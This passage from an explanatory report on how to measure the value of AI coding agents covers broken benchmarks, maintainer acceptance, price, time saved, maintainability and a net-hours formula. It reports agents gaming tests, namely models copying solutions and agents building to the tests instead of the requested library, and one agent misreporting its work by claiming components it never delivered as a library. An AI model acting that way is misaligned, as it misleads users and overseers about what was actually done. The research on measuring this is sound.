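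The audit also complicates Mehta's finding. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a competent agent may submit much the same correct change five times and fail five times. All four models failed eight of Mehta's 50 tasks on every run. Mehta attributes such cases to descriptions that point away from the real fix, but faulty tests would produce the same pattern.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two reviews examined those. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures could be too low.

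*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit, which estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's total also counts tasks whose tests are too easy. Without the tasks that reviewers classed mainly as having weak tests, OpenAI's two figures fall to 23.3% and 24.7%, which is closer to the audit's estimate.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task would score 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Weak tests that accept unfinished work could account for some of these points, and copied answers could account for more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions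 from the projects' change histories.

These are failures of task and outcome validity, in the terms used earlier for capability. Better tests would fix many of them, but even a sound test covers only what its author thought to check.

### Request fulfilled

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a task on which they failed to deliver what the user had asked for, although the tests were sound. The agents received a working data table written with React, a common toolkit for web pages, and had to rebuild it with another toolkit, Angular, as a library (a set of parts that other programmers can use in their own programs). The instructions asked for reusable building blocks and explicitly ruled out a single demonstration page.

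The 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library, because a library does nothing visible until a program uses it. Some agents could not run the tests, while others could run them and see each test's name and result, but not its code. One set of instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", and a looser set left this out.

Ma and colleagues then read the delivered code to check whether four functions (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) really worked through the library. Each row of this table covers three runs.

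| Agent's model | Access to the tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with unused or missing library functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165 to 189 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the warning | 222 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without it | 222 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148 to 173 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 161 to 222 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without it | 221 to 222 | 3 |

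Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. With the tests, scores were almost perfect in 11 of 12 runs, but in seven of those 11 the agent had written some of the functions directly into the demonstration page. In the remaining run, the agent never ran the tests, built a genuine library and scored 161.

In one run that scored 221, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented the table's components, sorting, selection and resizing. But it delivered one file of 1,758 lines and no library. A programmer who wanted to use the table elsewhere would have had to start again.

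To confirm what they saw in the code, Ma and colleagues disabled library functions and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the page was using its own copy. In a Claude run where the page used the library, 12 of the 29 failed. This check needs no human judgment once someone has located the function, so a benchmark could include it in the score.

The experiment covers one task and two models, so it can't show how often this happens. The agents also didn't cheat in METR's sense, since they met every condition the tests checked, but they neglected an untested one. Four of Claude's six runs with test access kept the library fully in use, so a high score is compatible with fulfilling the request. But those four omitted the package file needed to publish the library and included no tests written by the agent. All three of Claude's runs without test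 access included the package file and the agent's own tests.

### Change accepted by maintainers

Maintainers, the people responsible for a program's code, decide whether to merge a proposed change, which means adding it to the official version. They can reject a change that does everything the user requested if it is long, ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to modify later. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) therefore define a "resolved" task as one whose solution the benchmark accepts, and warn that maintainers might reject it.

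In an experiment published in March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The changes in the main analysis had all passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they did not know who or what had written each change.

They accepted only 68% of those human changes. Acceptance is therefore an imperfect measure, since a second decision on the same code often differs from the first. To correct for this, the experimenters divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into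 the programs.

Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes when its changes were judged by the tests and 8 minutes when they were judged by the maintainers. Both estimates are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

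The most important caveat is that the agents had only one attempt. A human programmer whose change is rejected usually reads the comments and submits a better version, but the agents had no chance to. The experiment therefore measures first drafts, and the experimenters do not claim that agents cannot produce acceptable code. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

The maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current agents. The gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger gap there could reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's.

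The experimenters assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. They checked this on 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI's audit suggests that such cases may be more common, and 27 problems are too few to rule that out. If they are more common, the true gap is somewhat smaller.

At least one benchmark now tries to measure acceptance directly. Berndt and colleagues describe FrontierCode, which has 150 tasks written by the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. It aims to measure whether agents produce "mergeable code", and combines tests with a language model's judgment of, for example, whether the agent kept to the scope of the task. Berndt and colleagues leave convergent validity, or whether those judgments match what maintainers would decide, for future work.

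Even a perfect measure of acceptance would count every merge equally. Shayanfar and colleagues tested six agent configurations on 2,487 tasks and found that agents tended to succeed on changes that affected fewer parts of a program, and on code with fewer connections to the rest of the program. An agent could therefore get many changes merged while contributing little to the work that matters most to a firm.

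### Price paid

A benchmark can use prices to give larger jobs more weight. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) took software jobs from a freelance marketplace and scored a model by what clients had paid for the jobs it completed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to 240 freelance projects in fields including game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had cost $200 and taken a professional 11.5 hours.

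The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's, by the standard of what a reasonable client would accept. Two further measures use money. "Dollars earned" adds up the original prices of the projects the agent completed. "Autoflation" is the percentage by which the cost of the whole bundle falls if the client uses the cheapest successful method for each project:

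autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs) / (sum of the human costs)

Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them, and an agent completes only the first, for $10. Its automation rate is 33%. It earns $100, or 10% of the $1,000 available. Autoflation is 1 − (10 + 200 + 700)/1,000, or 9%. A firm that wants to know how much cheaper its work will become needs autoflation.

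When Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so this figure is not an estimate of what agents can do now. It is also weak evidence about code, because the designers left out back-end development, which would include most of the billing program. Evaluators could not easily assess that kind of work on a web page.

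More fundamentally, price records what a client once paid for human work, which can differ from what the result is worth to the client. If agents make a kind of program cheap to produce, its market price will fall even though the program is just as useful.

Autoflation also leaves out what the client spends on a failed attempt and on discovering that it failed. When the agent fails, the formula counts only the cost of hiring a person. In the three-project example, if the client spends $40 worth of time checking each of the agent's three deliverables, the checking costs $120, which is more than the $90 the agent saved.

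### Time saved

Time saved accounts for the time spent checking the agent's code, provided that the evaluator counts everybody's hours. The most direct way to measure it is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without an agent and compare the hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier evidence. Controlled experiments on isolated tasks found that AI tools made programmers 21% to 56% faster, while the largest field study of experienced open-source developers found that the tools made them 19% slower. The tools and tasks differed so much that averaging the results would be of little use.

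He et al. followed one company for 28 months. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

The team estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracting the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If one developer goes from 10 requests a month to 14 while the colleagues go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect of AI is three extra requests a month.

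Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and it kept rising with continued use. The company approached its target in April 2026, the tenth month. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain it either, because the added requests were larger. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. He and colleagues describe the company as an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools.

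A doubling of pull requests does not mean that each one took half the time, because some of the work moved to other people. The number of requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more requests than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company's chosen metric captured the faster writing but not these changes in review.

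Reversed changes and later fixes did not become more common, which is mildly reassuring. But people reverse or fix only the defects they notice, and the experiment on silent defects showed that reviewers easily miss such defects. The steady rate could mean that quality held up, or that it fell while people reviewed the code less closely.

There is weaker evidence that other organisations review AI-written code less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 224 organisations with AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for pull requests with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

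### Software people use and can maintain

Developers can save time writing code that nobody ends up using. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

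| Output | After adoption, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

A firm could honestly report a gain of 1,630% or 30% from the same tools, depending on the row it chose.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing a change or preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at later stages. One stage of such a model, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, would be

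Y = (0.5 × X^−3 + 0.5 × H^−3)^(−1/3)

where X is the code that arrives, H is human effort and Y is the stage's output, all starting at 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises only to 1.24. If X grew without limit, Y would never exceed 1.26. A better code-writing agent would add almost nothing at that point, while an agent that reduced the need for review could add a lot.

In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally grew after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The share of new apps that failed to find even a modest audience rose. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the extra apps may be poor or that people may take time to discover them, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

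Use is also the wrong measure for much of the code that firms write. The billing program has a fixed set of users, who will open it just as often whether or not it accepts a second date format. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude firms' internal software. For such programs, a more useful measure is how much work the next change takes.

That work depends partly on whether anyone understands the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computing students to build a small web game. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code and added new features to it without the agent.

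The agent group finished the first task faster and more accurately but did much worse on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did not do much better than the chatbot group at adding features, although they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent tended to do worse at adding features.

That last comparison needs care because the agent itself affected how accurate the first version was. Chatbot and agent users with the same score on the first task may therefore differ in other ways, such as skill or effort. The team adjusted for scores on a background quiz, which helps but cannot remove every difference. The direct comparison of understanding doesn't have this problem because the researchers assigned the tools at random.

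The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, and the students worked for under an hour on a game they would never have to maintain. Professionals may read more carefully when they expect to be responsible for the code. Developers' loss of understanding would also matter less if a later agent could make the next change just as well. He et al. cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more difficulty extending code written with AI help, but they also cite studies that found lower quality or more rework. It is still unclear whether agents' code is harder to maintain, and this can't be determined from a benchmark that scores each change on the day the agent writes it.

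### Net value

A test score can be far from the value of the work. In an invented example, a firm gives its agent 100 tasks. The agent's changes pass the tests on 60, and engineers review those 60 and merge 30. Each merge saves an engineer two hours of programming, and each review takes half an hour.

The 30 merged changes save the firm 60 hours of programming, but the 60 reviews take 30 hours, so the net saving is 30 hours. Someone who sees only the test score might estimate the saving at 60 × 2 = 120 hours, four times as much.

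For n reviewed changes and m merges, the calculation is

net hours = m × s − n × r − d × c

where s is the time each merge saves, r is the time each review takes, d is the number of defects that reviewers miss, and c is the average number of hours each of those defects costs later. Suppose two of the 30 merged changes contain a defect that nobody notices at first, and each eventually takes 10 hours to trace and repair. The 30 hours fall to 10. If each takes 15 hours, nothing is left.

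| Change to the example | Net hours saved |
|---|---|
| None (30 merges, 60 reviews, no missed defects) | 30 |
| Two missed defects at 10 hours each | 10 |
| No tests, so engineers must review all 100 changes | 10 |
| Reviews take an hour instead of half an hour | 0 |
| The agent revises the 30 rejected changes, engineers spend 15 minutes on each, and they merge 15 more | 52.5 |

The third row shows why tests are useful even when passing them proves little, since they keep 40 failed changes away from the reviewers. The last row shows how much the one-attempt rule in the maintainers' experiment could matter. A firm that lets its agents revise may get much more from them than it would expect from the merge rate of first drafts.

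If we ignore missed defects, the agent breaks even when engineers merge a share r/s of the changes they review, here 0.5/2, or 25%. If agents get better at long tasks, s will rise, but r may rise too because long changes take longer to review. A benchmark that recorded review time for every change would let a firm do this calculation with its own figures. The maintainers' experiment collected the two main inputs, review times and estimates of how long each change would take to write from scratch.

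The formula leaves out the price of running the agent, the benefit of work that nobody would otherwise have done, and the gradual harm of engineers becoming less familiar with their own program. It also treats the average defect as typical. If one defect in 50 sends wrong bills to every customer, an average over 30 merges usually won't include it.

### Why safety needs a separate score

The formula already subtracts the cost of defects, so a firm might also subtract the cost of leaks and other harm and rank its agents by the result.

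Suppose one agent saves 30 hours over 100 tasks and leaks nothing, while another saves 80 hours and leaks one customer file. If the firm counts a leak as 50 lost hours, the two agents tie. At 20 hours the second agent wins, and at 200 it does more harm than good. The ranking depends on a weight that the test did not measure, and readers who see only the net totals cannot substitute a different one.

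The total would also hide how uncertain the safety part is. A hundred tasks are enough to estimate engineers' hours fairly well, but an agent that leaks nothing in those tasks could still have a true leak rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 200 hours per leak, that rate would mean losing about 600 hours per 100 tasks, or 20 times what the first agent saved.

The gains and losses also fall on different people. The firm gets the saved hours, while the customers whose file leaked bear much of the harm. Adding the two together assumes that one can make up for the other, which the customers have not agreed to.

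The firm has to choose an agent, and any choice implies some trade-off between hours and leaks. There is good reason to make that trade-off openly, with both scores available, because a hospital and a game studio would reasonably make it differently. Some defects also belong in both scores. A flaw in the agent's code that lets outsiders read customer files takes the firm time to repair and also exposes its customers. Counting it twice would be a mistake if the scores were added together, but it is fine if they stay separate.

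Another way to avoid trade-offs is to let one serious failure cancel everything else. According to Berndt and colleagues, FrontierCode does this for quality, setting a task's weighted score to zero if the change fails any blocking criterion. A benchmark could treat leaks the same way, so that good code could not make up for a leak within a task. But a zero would not show whether the agent had done harm or merely poor work, and if scores were averaged over 100 tasks, one leak would barely lower the average when the other 99 results were good.

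The firm would do better to set a maximum leak rate first, reject agents that exceed it, and compare the rest by net hours. This takes more testing than the value score. To be 95% confident that an agent leaks in fewer than 1% of tasks, the firm needs about 300 runs without a leak, and those runs have to include the planted instructions and risky combinations of skills that ordinary coding tasks leave out.
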